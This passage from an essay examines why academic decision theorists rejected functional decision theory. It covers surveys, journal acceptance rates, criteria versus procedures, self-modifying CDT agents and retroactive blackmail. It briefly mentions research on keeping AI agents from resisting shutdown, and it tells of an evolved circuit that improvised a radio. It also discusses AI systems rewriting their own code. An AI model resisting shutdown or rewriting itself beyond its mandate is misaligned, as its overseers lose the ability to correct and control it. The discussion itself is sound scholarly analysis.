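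The commentator, a one-boxer, calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong" and tries to explain why. Only aesthetics (14 respondents) and ancient Greek and Roman philosophy (17) favoured one-boxing. The commentator suggests that people in such fields have absorbed less of the culture of analytic philosophy, so they answer more as the public would. He or she has low confidence in this explanation and concedes that it fits some fields badly. Philosophers of gender, race and sexuality, for example, took two boxes by 54% to 23%, though only 13 of them answered.

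Some people instead attribute the dispute to views of personal identity, saying that FDT's supporters identify with their algorithms and academics with their bodies. The survey provides little support for this explanation. Of 18 decision theorists who answered a question about personal identity, 67% favoured the psychological view, on which a person's survival depends on her psychology rather than her body. The figure for philosophers in comparable departments was 44%. As noted in the commentary, either the explanation is wrong or decision theorists have not drawn the consequences of their own view.

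The claim about beginners is less well supported than the claim about specialists. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two online experiments in which Americans imagined being on a game show. The host offers them $1,000. A machine that has never erred in two million predictions has already predicted whether they will accept. If it predicted that they would refuse, $1 million is already in their bank account. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing.

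In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused the money. In the second, 61 of 92 took it. For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the machine collected its information before the show, recruited people through a different website, and asked participants about all four possible outcomes instead of only the two in which the machine is right. They think the change in questions mattered most, because a 1992 study by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky used wording similar to the added sentence, and 65% of its 40 participants still took one box.

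In both experiments the researchers dropped about 70% of their recruits, mostly for failing attention checks and comprehension questions, so the samples are small and unusual. Even so, a majority that reverses after such small changes is weak evidence of what beginners naturally think. The researchers suspect that one-boxers tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal link. If so, critics of FDT can say that specialists have learned to avoid a confusion. But the lay two-boxers were not reasoning like causal decision theorists either. Defenders of CDT say that a two-boxer should still be pleased to learn that she took one box, since that would mean she is probably rich, yet 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second experiment preferred to learn that they had two-boxed.

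Neither experiment included the transparent-box or predicted-blackmail problems, where FDT disagrees with both older theories. There is still only anecdotal evidence of how many beginners like FDT itself, and not just one-boxing.

### Who counts as an expert

Some defenders of FDT reply that critics reach a rejection rate near 100% by counting only philosophers who publish in academic journals. If philosophers at AI companies and independent research organisations accept FDT as often as these defenders say, the count is badly skewed. But the defenders give no names or numbers, so their claim does not yet offset the rejection by academic philosophers. A fair recount would also have to account for how these people came to their views, because one of the independent research organisations is MIRI, where FDT was developed and where staff would be expected to accept it.

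The academic literature offers firmer evidence. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* lists several philosophers who have argued for one-boxing without relying on EDT, including Gauthier in 1986, Edward McClennen in 1990, Meacham in 2010 and Spohn in 2012. Their theories differ from FDT, but they show that some qualified people have looked for an alternative to CDT and EDT and thought they had found one. A handful of names over several decades also fits the critics' claim that such ideas have long been available without winning many people over.

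A MIRI researcher gave a more personal reply in 2019. The researcher had read Schwarz's and MacAskill's criticisms, felt able to follow them, and found them unpersuasive. The critics also seemed to the researcher to have missed some of the arguments and motivations for FDT. The researcher was more comfortable disagreeing with experts when able to point to specific mistakes, but granted that this was not obviously a sound policy. The researcher also guessed that Schwarz's complaints about missing literature were completely legitimate.

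This answer is reasonable up to a point, since people defer to experts mainly when they can't assess the experts' reasons, and have less need to when they can. But people who have misunderstood an argument usually think they have understood it. One check is whether the critics recognise their own arguments in the replies, and Schwarz did not recognise his.

In 2020 a reader of Schwarz's post *On Functional Decision Theory* told him about a reply that people on LessWrong thought highly of. According to this reply, someone who receives a blackmail letter may be a hypothetical version of herself, whose choice determines whether the real one gets a letter. Schwarz said that the reply misread his post. He roughly understood its point, but found no argument that the history of a situation affects which choice is right within it.

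Two years later another defender accused Schwarz of major mistakes, including the claim that FDT recommends refusing even a very small demand. The defender pointed out that FDT recommends paying if the blackmailer is unreliable enough. Schwarz agreed, but answered that a fallible blackmailer can still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. In both exchanges each side thought the other had missed the point, so someone who feels they understand the experts may still be wrong.

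Schwarz added in the second exchange that the "hubris" of FDT's usual defenders was another reason for its poor reception, though he called this anecdotal. If he is right, the defenders' manner accounts for a little of the rejection, and the theory's faults account for less of it. Their manner can hardly account for all of it, because Schwarz and MacAskill both expressed respect for the people involved and still rejected FDT.

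The critics' argument is weakest where it relies on experts having considered FDT "at length". MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* partly because academics had said so little about it in public. The June 2026 essay recommends two critiques, and only Schwarz's is by a specialist in decision theory. Alexander's rule of thumb therefore fits this case poorly. A few philosophers have explained in detail why they think FDT is wrong, but most have said nothing. Some of the philosophers who said nothing may have read it and dismissed it privately, but many have probably never read it, given how many respondents in 2020 didn't answer even the question about Newcomb's problem.

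Defenders also doubt that academic ambition would have exposed the truth by now, because so few people work on these questions. The 48 specialists in the 2020 survey suggest the field's size, though they are not all of it. In a field that small, a promising theory could go undeveloped for years. But one sound refutation is enough to defeat a theory, even in a small field. If Schwarz or MacAskill has produced one, that argument counts against FDT, and the number of colleagues who agree adds little.

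### What one journal's decision can show

The rejection of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper was an editorial decision about a single manuscript. Schwarz himself played down its significance, writing that highly ranked philosophy journals accept under 5% of submissions, "so almost everything gets rejected".

Published figures support his claim for the most selective journals. PJIP, a project that collects operating statistics from philosophy journals, found acceptance rates of 1.5% at *Ethics* and 2.2% at the *Philosophical Review* in its 2023–2024 survey. The *Journal of Philosophy*, which published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, received 238 submissions from March to May 2024 and accepted four papers. Other journals accept a much larger share. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* accepted 10% in 2024, and the average across the 50 journals that gave PJIP a rate was 21.1%.

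Low acceptance rates partly reflect a shortage of space. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted one of the 403 papers submitted in the first half of 2025. According to an update to the post, the number looks worse than it is because it leaves out papers submitted earlier and accepted in that period. But the philosopher Brian Weatherson commented that a journal with 30 times more submissions than space has few options. Such a journal has to reject good papers as well as bad ones.

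An invented example shows what follows. Suppose a journal accepts 15% of sound papers and 4% of unsound ones, and that before hearing its decision we think a particular paper is as likely to be sound as not. It rejects 85% of sound papers and 96% of unsound ones, so:

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{rejected})=\frac{0.85}{0.85+0.96}\approx 0.47$$

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{0.15}{0.15+0.04}\approx 0.79$$

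Rejection lowers the chance that the paper is sound from 50% to about 47%, while acceptance raises it to about 79%. Rejection is weak evidence because a selective journal rejects nearly all papers, including most sound ones. If both acceptance rates were halved, to 7.5% for sound papers and 2% for unsound ones, acceptance would still raise the chance to about 79%, but rejection would lower it only to about 49%.

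The paper by Yudkowsky and Soares had already gone through one round of revision, however, and a rejection at that stage may be stronger evidence against a paper. Weatherson estimated that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted about 90% of the papers it invited authors to revise in the previous year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a journal accepts 95% of sound papers at this stage and 75% of unsound ones. A rejection would then lower the probability that a paper is sound from 50% to about 17%. Rates at the unnamed journal may be quite different, and Schwarz thought the paper could still have been published after more work. But the low acceptance rate for all submissions is not by itself a reason to dismiss this rejection.

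"Sound" in these examples can only mean good enough to publish. Schwarz separated that question from whether FDT is true, and journals publish papers defending both CDT and EDT, at least one of which is mistaken. The acceptance of *Cheating Death in Damascus* is good evidence that it met professional standards, but much weaker evidence for FDT, for the same reason that the other rejection is weak evidence against FDT.

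The example also assumes that referees can tell sound papers from unsound ones to some degree. Studies in other fields suggest that they can, though not very well:

- *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* found agreement between reviewers of about 0.4 for both significance and rigour, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Most disagreements were small, and 86% of scores matched or differed by one point on a six-point scale.
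- Communications of the ACM's *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment* describes a computer science conference at which two committees judged the same submissions. Nine papers were clear accepts for one committee, and the other committee rejected four of them.
- *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (2025) likewise found low correlation between reviewers at two conferences held in 2023.

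*Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?* reaches a similar conclusion by simulating peer review. Better papers get better reviews, but reviewers differ so much in what they value that luck strongly affects which papers are accepted. Philosophers may agree more than these reviewers do, or less. Disagreement is also not always a defect. In a 2025 article, summarised in Aarhus University's *New article by Brad Wray*, the philosopher of science Brad Wray argues that critics of peer review have made too much of disagreement among reviewers.

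Schwarz published many of his reasons as a referee, so the rejection itself adds little. Readers can check some of these reasons for themselves, such as his objection that Joyce's theorem has conditions FDT does not meet. Others rest on his judgement. For example, he thinks it would be insane not to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, but he concedes that this is "not much of an objection", since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. An expert's intuition about such a case may be better than a beginner's, but that is part of what the two sides dispute.

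### A divided profession

Specialists also disagree about the two established theories. About 73% of them favour taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21% favour taking one, so at least a fifth are wrong about the best-known problem in their field, and nearly three quarters are if one-boxing is right. They have not settled the problem since it was published in 1969. A field this divided can't easily certify a third theory. If specialists were split equally among CDT, EDT and FDT, two thirds would reject the correct theory, whichever of the three it was.

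Joel Katzav and Krist Vaesen draw a broader conclusion from disagreements like this. Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* describes their argument that no approach to philosophy has proved reliable on substantive questions, so there is no good reason to prefer the standards of mainstream philosophy when deciding what to publish. If FDT's defenders used this argument, they would also have to give less weight to the fact that *Cheating Death in Damascus* was accepted for publication.

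Expert opinion can still count even though decision theorists are divided. CDT and EDT both have many opponents, but each also has defenders who know the objections well and have kept their view. FDT has no documented defender of that kind among academic decision theorists. The CDT and EDT camps have argued with each other for decades, so they can't both be rejecting FDT merely because they share a rival theory.

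But CDT and EDT share the premise that, in the transparent boxes and the blackmail case, the agent should take what she has seen as settled and choose the better of the acts still open to her. Under FDT, she should not reason this way. The agreement of the two camps therefore gives some support to that premise, but it does not amount to two independent refutations of FDT.

Counting individual experts raises a similar problem. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each member judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. If each member has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 91% of the time in a group of 45, but only 65% of the time in a group of three.

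Specialists in decision theory do not judge independently. They read the same books, learn from one another's teachers, and work through the same examples. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group of *n* correlated ones is worth, where *ρ* is the average correlation between any two members:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between specialists' judgments, *ρ*, were 0.3, 45 specialists would provide about as much evidence as three independent judges. Nobody has measured the real figure. People may also choose the field because of views they already hold. A student who finds two-boxing absurd may decide not to study decision theory, and the survey can't distinguish this selection from students changing their minds as they learn.

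Smith (2024) takes this line of thought furthest in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' judgements, to argue that agreement among philosophers is not even an initial reason to think that what they agree on is true. That seems too strong for this case. Training can pass on a shared bias, but it also teaches people to notice what a theory leaves out. One such omission is functional decision theory's lack of an account of counterpossibles, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves acknowledge.

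Shared training is a reason to discount agreement among FDT's supporters as well. In a 2012 survey of LessWrong readers, 61% favoured one-boxing and 7% favoured two-boxing. Almost every post about decision theory on the site had either argued for one-boxing or assumed it. A large majority of LessWrong readers is therefore no better evidence than a large majority of specialists, and most of those readers had less training in the subject.

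The most useful opinions would come from people whose other commitments don't already determine their view of FDT. A two-boxer's rejection of the theory is predictable, and so is a MIRI researcher's acceptance of it. Levinstein comes closest to having the required independence, since he has defended FDT in print and now leans towards EDT, which also recommends one-boxing. But he has not said which part of the argument for FDT he thinks fails.

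## The view that philosophers were answering a different question

People who cite philosophers' rejection of FDT as evidence against it assume that decision theorists and MIRI's researchers were working on the same problem. Several people who know both groups doubt this. They say that academic decision theorists ask what makes an act rational, whereas alignment researchers ask what algorithm to build into an AI system. If so, a philosopher could be right to reject FDT as an answer to the first question without having considered the second.

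### Judging an act and building an agent

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, distinguished criteria of rightness from decision procedures in an online discussion in November 2019. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act rational, whether or not anyone reasons by it. A decision procedure is the method an agent follows in choosing. "CDT" can refer to either. Garfinkel wrote R_CDT for the criterion that a decision is rational only if it can be expected to cause the largest increase in value. He wrote P_CDT for the procedure of taking only actions that are rational under R_CDT. His impression was that philosophers who discuss CDT usually mean the criterion and alignment researchers usually mean the procedure.

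Someone who accepts R_CDT can have good reason not to build an agent that runs P_CDT. Suppose an engineer is designing an AI system that will face Newcomb's problem next week, and the predictor will study the finished system before filling the boxes. If the engineer accepts R_CDT, she can reason like this:

1. Building the system is an act, so R_CDT applies to it. She should build whichever system can be expected to cause the best outcome.
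2. The predictor will examine what she builds, so her design has a causal effect on the forecast and therefore on what goes into box B.
3. A system that runs P_CDT will take both boxes. The predictor will probably foresee this, so the system can expect $11,000. A system that takes only box B can expect $990,000.
4. She should therefore build the system that takes only box B.
5. Next week, once the boxes are in place, that system will leave $1,000 behind for nothing, and by R_CDT its choice will be irrational.

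The last two steps are consistent because they assess different acts, her act this week and the system's act next week. Garfinkel was sympathetic to CDT but did not want anyone to build AI systems that always act as CDT recommends. He thought that, under most proposed criteria of rightness, it can be rational to build an agent that sometimes behaves irrationally.

MacAskill had made the same distinction two months earlier in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, using chess as an example. Checkmate decides who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play badly. She also needs rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. MacAskill thought Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly asking which procedure would earn an agent the most over her lifetime, then judging acts by whether they fit that procedure. CDT and EDT assess acts directly, so he concluded that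 FDT was "not playing the same game" and found it odd that a whole paper compared the three as rivals.

MacAskill did not think this helped FDT much. He thought the best procedure to code into an AI would be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and would depend on the agent's computing power and on what the world is like. He follows rough heuristics in his own life and is glad to, since no human brain could constantly carry out the calculations that any of the three theories requires. He also thought that CDT could accommodate what was attractive about FDT. His "global" version of CDT applies the causal standard to characters and rules as well as to acts. On this version, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because other people respond to one's character.

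### Christiano's and Shlegeris's explanations

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, gave a similar explanation to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. The main interview is *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), and *Christiano decision theory excerpt* is a transcript of part of an outtake. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, asked why philosophers had shown so little interest in theories like UDT. Christiano replied that there were two separate disputes. One is between causal and evidential reasoning, and he thought people in both communities were uncertain about it. The other is about updatelessness, which means sticking to the policy that looked best in advance, even when it is bad for the agent in the situation she ends up in.

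Christiano considered the second dispute largely semantic and thought it came down to the question "what is the project of decision theory?" For people who build AI systems, the point is to understand decisions well enough to encode them in a machine. Christiano believed that nearly everyone would prefer something updateless for that purpose, and that even causal decision theorists would advise against building a CDT agent because it would have bad consequences. The remaining disagreement was about which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right".

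This explanation fits the transparent boxes, Parfit's hitchhiker and the predicted blackmail, where FDT differs from both older theories because it doesn't update. It doesn't explain why most specialists take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where there is nothing to update on. Christiano did not claim that this part of the dispute was verbal.

There is also little direct evidence of what causal decision theorists would build. Christiano admitted that philosophers "don't think that much about that question". Buck Shlegeris, the MIRI researcher who in 2019 found the published criticisms unpersuasive, wondered whether Christiano was being too charitable to the philosophers. Garfinkel answered that he knew at least a few other people who favoured CDT and that, as far as he knew, none wanted AI systems to follow it consistently, though he acknowledged that this was a small sample.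 The five steps above give better support than anyone's impression of the field, because they show that a causal decision theorist who thought about the question would have to agree in a case like that one.

Christiano allowed that some of the disagreement might be about facts. An agent at the cash machine in Parfit's hitchhiker could wonder whether she is real or only imagined by the driver as he works out what she would do. If she takes that possibility seriously, paying may get the real agent out of the desert. Whether an imagined person could have such thoughts is a question about minds, and people who agree on what decision theory is for could still disagree about it.

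Shlegeris had a different guess about why philosophers were unenthusiastic. He borrowed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's contrast between two attitudes to quantum mechanics. Some people regard the fundamental equations as real and tables and chairs as rough descriptions of their solutions, while others regard the tables and chairs as real and the equations as tools. Shlegeris suspected that most decision theorists were of the second kind, and so were less drawn to asking which decision theory would have good results if he created an intelligent agent that used it, a question he considered simple and fundamental. This might explain why philosophers found the work uninteresting, but it gives no reason to think they were wrong about it. Shlegeris also said that philosophers were often ineffective at answering the questions he cared about, so another example did not surprise him.

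### Normative, constructive and descriptive questions

Garfinkel's distinction is part of a broader division of the subject. Normative decision theory is about how an agent ought to choose. Descriptive decision theory, which includes the game-show experiments on Newcomb's problem, is about how people and other agents do choose. Constructive decision theory uses ideas from the field to design and train artificial agents. The term "constructive" comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who uses it for his own research in the Future of Life Institute profile *Elliott Thornley*.

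Thornley works mainly on how to ensure that powerful AI agents never resist being shut down. He proposes training them to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent could care about how well it does in a given time without preferring a longer time to a shorter one. Whether the proposal works depends on whether developers can train an agent to have these preferences and whether the agent is then safe and useful, not on whether a rational person would have them.

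Academics in other fields have taken up design questions too. According to *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, game theory and related fields usually start from agents whose identities, preferences and beliefs are given. But the designer of an AI system has to choose what it aims at, and even where one agent ends and the next begins. People who work on such problems might be better placed than a philosophy journal's reviewers to assess FDT as a contribution to design.

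The word "normative" causes some confusion here. In *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, mattmacdermott applies it to research on how to build an ideal agent in principle, and counts decision theory as an example. A philosopher would probably call that goal constructive. Philosophers and these researchers could therefore agree that FDT is a normative theory while meaning different things by "normative".

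Philosophers also expect decision theory to explain how an agent should reason, not just to judge acts. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, describes his view that decision theory has three roles, including an action-guiding role, in which it lets an agent reason her way to a choice, and a normative role, in which it lets someone assess whether an agent is rational. Philosophers could therefore reasonably ask whether FDT explains how an agent should reason.

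### What Yudkowsky and Soares set out to show

If philosophers misread FDT as a theory of rational action, Yudkowsky and Soares encouraged them to. They stated a "normative principle for action" in their abstract and promised philosophical justifications for FDT as a normative theory. In their conclusion, they suggested that it "may be the correct normative theory of rational choice". Their examples include a person deciding whether to go to the gym, and they wrote that one should refuse the blackmailer "in real life!" In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accordingly described their view as a claim about which patterns of behaviour are rational, and objected to that claim.

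Yudkowsky and Soares also conflated the criterion with the procedure. In their overview, they described a rational agent as one who follows a decision procedure that determines which of its own outputs causes the best outcome. On that definition, an agent is rational because of how she reasons, and a critic who wants to know what makes a single act rational has to work that out himself.

An earlier MIRI paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015), gave a purpose closer to engineering. Soares and Fallenstein argued that developers of very capable AI systems could not rely on testing alone, because the systems might later face situations nobody had imagined. They described an experiment in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to evolve a circuit that oscillates. In simulation it would have done so, but on real hardware it turned the tracks on its circuit board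 into a makeshift radio and picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. They wrote that trusting a system in new conditions requires understanding why its way of choosing should lead to good decisions.

They therefore wanted a precise definition of the best available decision in any situation. Nobody could run such a definition as a program, but they thought that anyone who could not say what finding the best decision means in theory was probably not ready to write heuristics for finding it in practice. This is a third project, distinct from both assessing human acts and writing code for an AI. It resembles the philosophers' project more than the label "engineering" suggests, because its goal is a standard of good decisions.

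In the same paper, Soares and Fallenstein moved from a claim about design to a claim about action within a few sentences. They said that if we are writing the algorithm for an agent that will play against a perfect copy of itself, we should not have it follow CDT. A causal decision theorist could agree, since the algorithm will determine what both copies do. They added that "you" would do better to cooperate if you were ever in that position. Causal decision theorists deny this, and it does not follow from the first claim.

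Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, rejected the idea that the two groups had different questions. He argued that what makes a decision good is the same question for a brain as for a machine, and that moving a way of deciding from one to the other does not change whether it is working correctly. Similarly, the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, even though they reach their answers by different methods.

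Bensinger also denied that MIRI studied decision theory out of fear that someone would install CDT in an AI. MIRI's researchers took the strange recommendations of CDT and EDT as a sign that people did not understand decision-making, even at the level of what makes a decision right. They hoped that clearing up the confusion would help with other questions about how agents pursue goals. Bensinger said that they cared mainly about the criterion of rightness, and that this was why the theory's name refers to functions, which are defined by their outputs, rather than algorithms, which are particular ways of computing them.

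If Bensinger is right about MIRI's aims, FDT and CDT are rivals after all. Garfinkel suggested a possible rival criterion, which he called R_UDT. It counts an action as rational only if it would have been chosen by the decision procedure that would produce the most expected value if the agent followed it consistently over her lifetime. Proponents of success-first decision theory, which judges decision theories by how well their followers fare, have defended related ideas. Garfinkel thought R_UDT would be an important departure from the academic mainstream and that decision theorists should care a great deal about whether it was true. He was less sure that it mattered to AI developers, because R_CDT also recommends building systems that one-box.

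### Son of CDT

Bensinger's main argument against CDT depends on what an agent would do if she could change how she makes decisions. An AI system that runs P_CDT and can edit its own code will sometimes expect better results from running a different program. Alignment researchers call the program it would then choose to run "son of CDT".

Suppose such a system learns on Monday that it will face Newcomb's problem on Wednesday. If the predictor will scan its code on Tuesday, the system can make box B likely to be full by rewriting itself as a one-boxer on Monday. If the predictor scanned it on Sunday, a rewrite on Monday comes too late to affect the forecast, and taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more. The system would therefore choose a successor that takes one box if the scan came after the rewrite and both boxes if it came before. Soares and Fallenstein noticed the same dependence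 on timing in the prisoner's dilemma. If someone can reprogram an agent after it has been copied but before it plays, CDT recommends reprogramming it to defect against the copy.

Bensinger considered this a peculiar rule. He described a voter who adopts it at age 20 and belongs to a group whose members all gain if enough of them vote. He thought she would coordinate with friends whose thinking came to resemble hers the following summer, but would ignore any resemblance that came from growing up together. Garfinkel doubted that she would coordinate in either case. Changing how she decides would not cause her friends to vote, so she would have no reason by CDT's standard to do it.

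Garfinkel's correction seems right. In Newcomb's problem, an agent gains by rewriting its code because the predictor reads the new code, whereas nobody reads the voter's mind. A successor of CDT takes a correlation into account only when the rewrite helps cause the other party's behaviour. Because causes come before their effects, it ignores correlations that existed before the rewrite. This makes the successor less arbitrary than Bensinger suggested, but also means it cooperates in fewer situations.

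Philosophers call a criterion "self-effacing" if it sometimes recommends that people not reason by it. Bensinger criticised CDT for being self-effacing, for relying on self-modification to do well by its own standard, and for ending up with an inelegant rule. Yudkowsky and Soares believed that FDT is stable in fair problems, their informal term for problems whose outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. An FDT agent holding a blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT, even temporarily, because she would expect agents who make that switch to receive more letters.

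Garfinkel agreed that self-effacement was some evidence against R_CDT, but moral philosophers usually treat it as a weak objection. Many people think utilitarians would do more good if they did not calculate the effects of every act, but few think this proves utilitarianism false. He gave more weight to the principle that it is never rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse, which he called "Don't Make Things Worse". R_UDT violates this principle, most starkly in MacAskill's Bomb case. Bensinger answered that following the principle as a general policy itself makes things worse, because agents known to follow it lose money to predictors.

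No criterion can satisfy both demands in all these cases. Garfinkel said he had only his intuition for preferring one to the other. Another participant asked why there should be a single correct criterion, and compared this to voting systems, where mathematicians have proved that no method has every property one would like. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* defends a similar position, that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. Garfinkel thought this was conceivable. If it were true, he said, AI researchers would have even less reason to read the academic literature, because its question would have no answer.

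### Retroactive blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed a variant of the predicted blackmail that a CDT agent cannot escape by rewriting itself. A researcher who can predict an AI system perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus. If she releases it, it will cost her and the system $150 million each unless the system pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the system will pay.

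Suppose first that the system can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code. If it rewrites itself to refuse to pay, she will read the new code and not release the virus, so the system will lose nothing. If it remains willing to pay, she will release the virus and the system will lose $100 million. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, and the blackmail fails.

In the retroactive version, the researcher already has the original code when the system gets its chance. She has not yet decided whether to release the virus, but she will base her decision on that original code, from which she can also work out how the system will rewrite itself. The system's losses, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

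| | Virus released | Virus not released |
|---|---|---|
| Successor pays | 100 | 0 |
| Successor refuses | 150 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that she releases the virus. Nothing the system does to itself now can causally affect *p*, because the researcher is working from a copy of its old code. A successor that pays has an expected loss of 100*p*, and one that refuses has an expected loss of 150*p*, so CDT recommends a successor that pays. The researcher can do the same calculation and see that the original system will leave itself willing to pay, so she releases the virus and collects $100 million.

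A system that had run FDT from the start would have refused, as in the predicted blackmail, and lost nothing. The result doesn't refute R_CDT, because a causal decision theorist can say that the system was unlucky in its original code and then did the best it could. But it is a counterexample to the suggestion that CDT agents who can edit themselves would end up with everything FDT offers.

A human engineer is in a better position than this system. If she writes the original code before the researcher obtains it, R_CDT recommends that she write a refuser from the start. Someone who accepts R_CDT can therefore recognize that retroactive blackmail is a reason not to build P_CDT into an AI and rely on the AI to improve itself.

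The criterion matters more when the engineer's own decision is correlated with someone else's. Suppose two engineers at different companies reason alike, and each builds a system that will play a single prisoner's dilemma against the other's, with the payoffs of the twin case. Neither system can read the other's code. This is the twin prisoner's dilemma with the choice moved from the players to their builders, so an engineer who accepts R_CDT will build a defector and one who accepts FDT will build a cooperator. Late in the discussion, Garfinkel similarly wrote that he was less sure how far the criteria would agree about AI design, because they might diverge where cooperation without any causal contact was at stake.

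### The proposal to call it commitment theory

In July 2026, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum took up the remarks by Christiano and MacAskill. It suggested that people on LessWrong who thought they were doing decision theory might actually have been doing what it called "commitment theory", which studies what an agent should bind herself to do.

The proposal starts from the shared view that anyone who could bind herself in advance to refuse a blackmailer who predicts well should do so. Because nobody can foresee every such situation, the writer recommends making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. Someone who has made this commitment pays the driver $1,000 in Parfit's hitchhiker and refuses the blackmailer, so in practice she acts as FDT recommends. She may still wish she could keep the money, and she need not believe she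 is affecting the past.

FDT's defenders would concede a lot by adopting the name. Decision theory would be about which choices are rational, and commitment theory about how "we should force our future selves to be irrational". Once the letter has arrived, paying would be rational, as CDT and EDT imply, and refusing would be what a committed person does anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to stop calling FDT a new theory of instrumental rationality. In return, critics who found some of the theory's recommendations absurd could accept the behaviour without accepting that it was rational at the time. The writer does not fully endorse this compromise, believing that the metaphysical questions are ultimately unavoidable and that the usual LessWrong view is closer to the truth.

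The new name would leave several problems in place. Commitment theory covers only updatelessness. One still has to know which correlations count to work out what commitment would have been good when dealing with a near-copy of oneself, so the difficulty about counterpossibles remains. A commitment also takes effect only when someone makes it, which brings back the timing problem in retroactive blackmail. The writer considers this harmless for human beings, since nobody has modelled their earlier selves in enough detail for it to matter. This is less reassuring for an AI system, because someone else may hold its original code. There is also the psychological question of whether a person can bind herself just by resolving to. The writer's example of a successful resolution is getting up early because one told oneself to the night before.

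The change would not take the subject away from philosophers, who already have a literature on binding oneself and on choices spread over time. MacAskill's global CDT addresses some of the same questions. The writer objects that it fails in a problem called counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for money. On heads, it gives her a much larger sum if she is someone who would have paid on tails. If the laws of nature had settled the toss beforehand, heads was never possible. An agent who first considers the problem after seeing tails will then find no benefit in being someone who pays, even if she evaluates her character and not just her act. The general commitment still requires her to pay. Philosophers could assess this argument as well as anyone else, whatever the subject is called. Soares and Fallenstein had already written in a footnote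 that the label "decision theory" was secondary for them.

### What rejection and acceptance would mean

If alignment researchers were asking what to build, the journal's rejection of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper is little evidence about whether FDT is useful for that purpose. Schwarz did not assess whether a system based on FDT would behave well, and his role as referee did not require him to. His complaint that the paper misjudged FDT's rivals could be entirely fair without settling what to build. The same applies to MacAskill's verdict on FDT as a criterion, but not to his separate claim that the best program would be messier than any of the three theories.

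If philosophers were answering a different question, the publication of *Cheating Death in Damascus* would also be no evidence about whether to use functional decision theory in designing an AI, since its referees presumably judged an argument about rational choice. A defender who dismisses philosophers' rejection of the theory for this reason cannot then cite the paper's acceptance as external validation of MIRI's alignment work.

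Anyone who agrees with Bensinger also can't use the defence. He held that there is one question about good decisions, that philosophers were working on it too, and that most of them had the wrong answer. On that view, decision theorists were competent to judge FDT, and their failure to accept it needs another explanation.

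## The view that philosophy was the right judge and the case was badly made

Bensinger partly blamed MIRI for FDT's reception. He said MIRI "just isn't very good at dialoguing with philosophers" and had too many other priorities to make the effort he wanted. He thought the 2017 paper was badly positioned in the literature because it was written by AI researchers who did not know that literature well. Schwarz, as a referee, had made the same complaint.

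He thought the subject suited philosophers. People assume, for example, that they can control physical outcomes but not mathematical facts, and he saw examining such assumptions as ordinary work for analytic philosophers.

Some philosophers would agree that MIRI made its case badly. Hilary Greaves, then at Oxford, told an interviewer that nobody had written up functional, timeless or updateless decision theory with the precision usual in work on CDT and EDT. She could not tell whether these theories were a genuine competitor or intriguing ideas that might lead to one.

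A better-informed paper could have built on a lot of earlier philosophy. Bensinger classed MIRI's work as "success-first" decision theory, a label from Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) for theories that tie rationality to how well their followers fare. Philosophers had been proposing such theories since the 1980s.

### Earlier theories of the same kind

CDT evaluates an act at the moment of choice, after the predictor has made its prediction. Most of FDT's academic predecessors evaluate something larger, such as a character or a plan, and do so from an earlier point. Leaving $1,000 behind can then be rational.

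David Gauthier evaluated dispositions in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), a book mainly about morality. MacIntosh outlines its argument in two steps in *Two Gauthiers?*. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because it brings the most utility one can practically get from dealing with them. Second, once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when she could gain more by cheating. Gauthier later applied this thinking to Newcomb's problem and held that someone who sees $1,001,000 in two transparent boxes may rationally take only the $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares published the same verdict nearly thirty years later.

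Parfit (2001) rejected Gauthier's second step. He argued that it can be rational for someone to give herself a disposition that is in her interests, but irrational for her to act on it. MacAskill and Garfinkel made essentially this reply to FDT in 2019. Parfit also pointed out that being disposed to carry out our threats and ignore other people's could be in our interests. He saw this as a problem for Gauthier, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares count ignoring a blackmailer's threat among the attractions of FDT.

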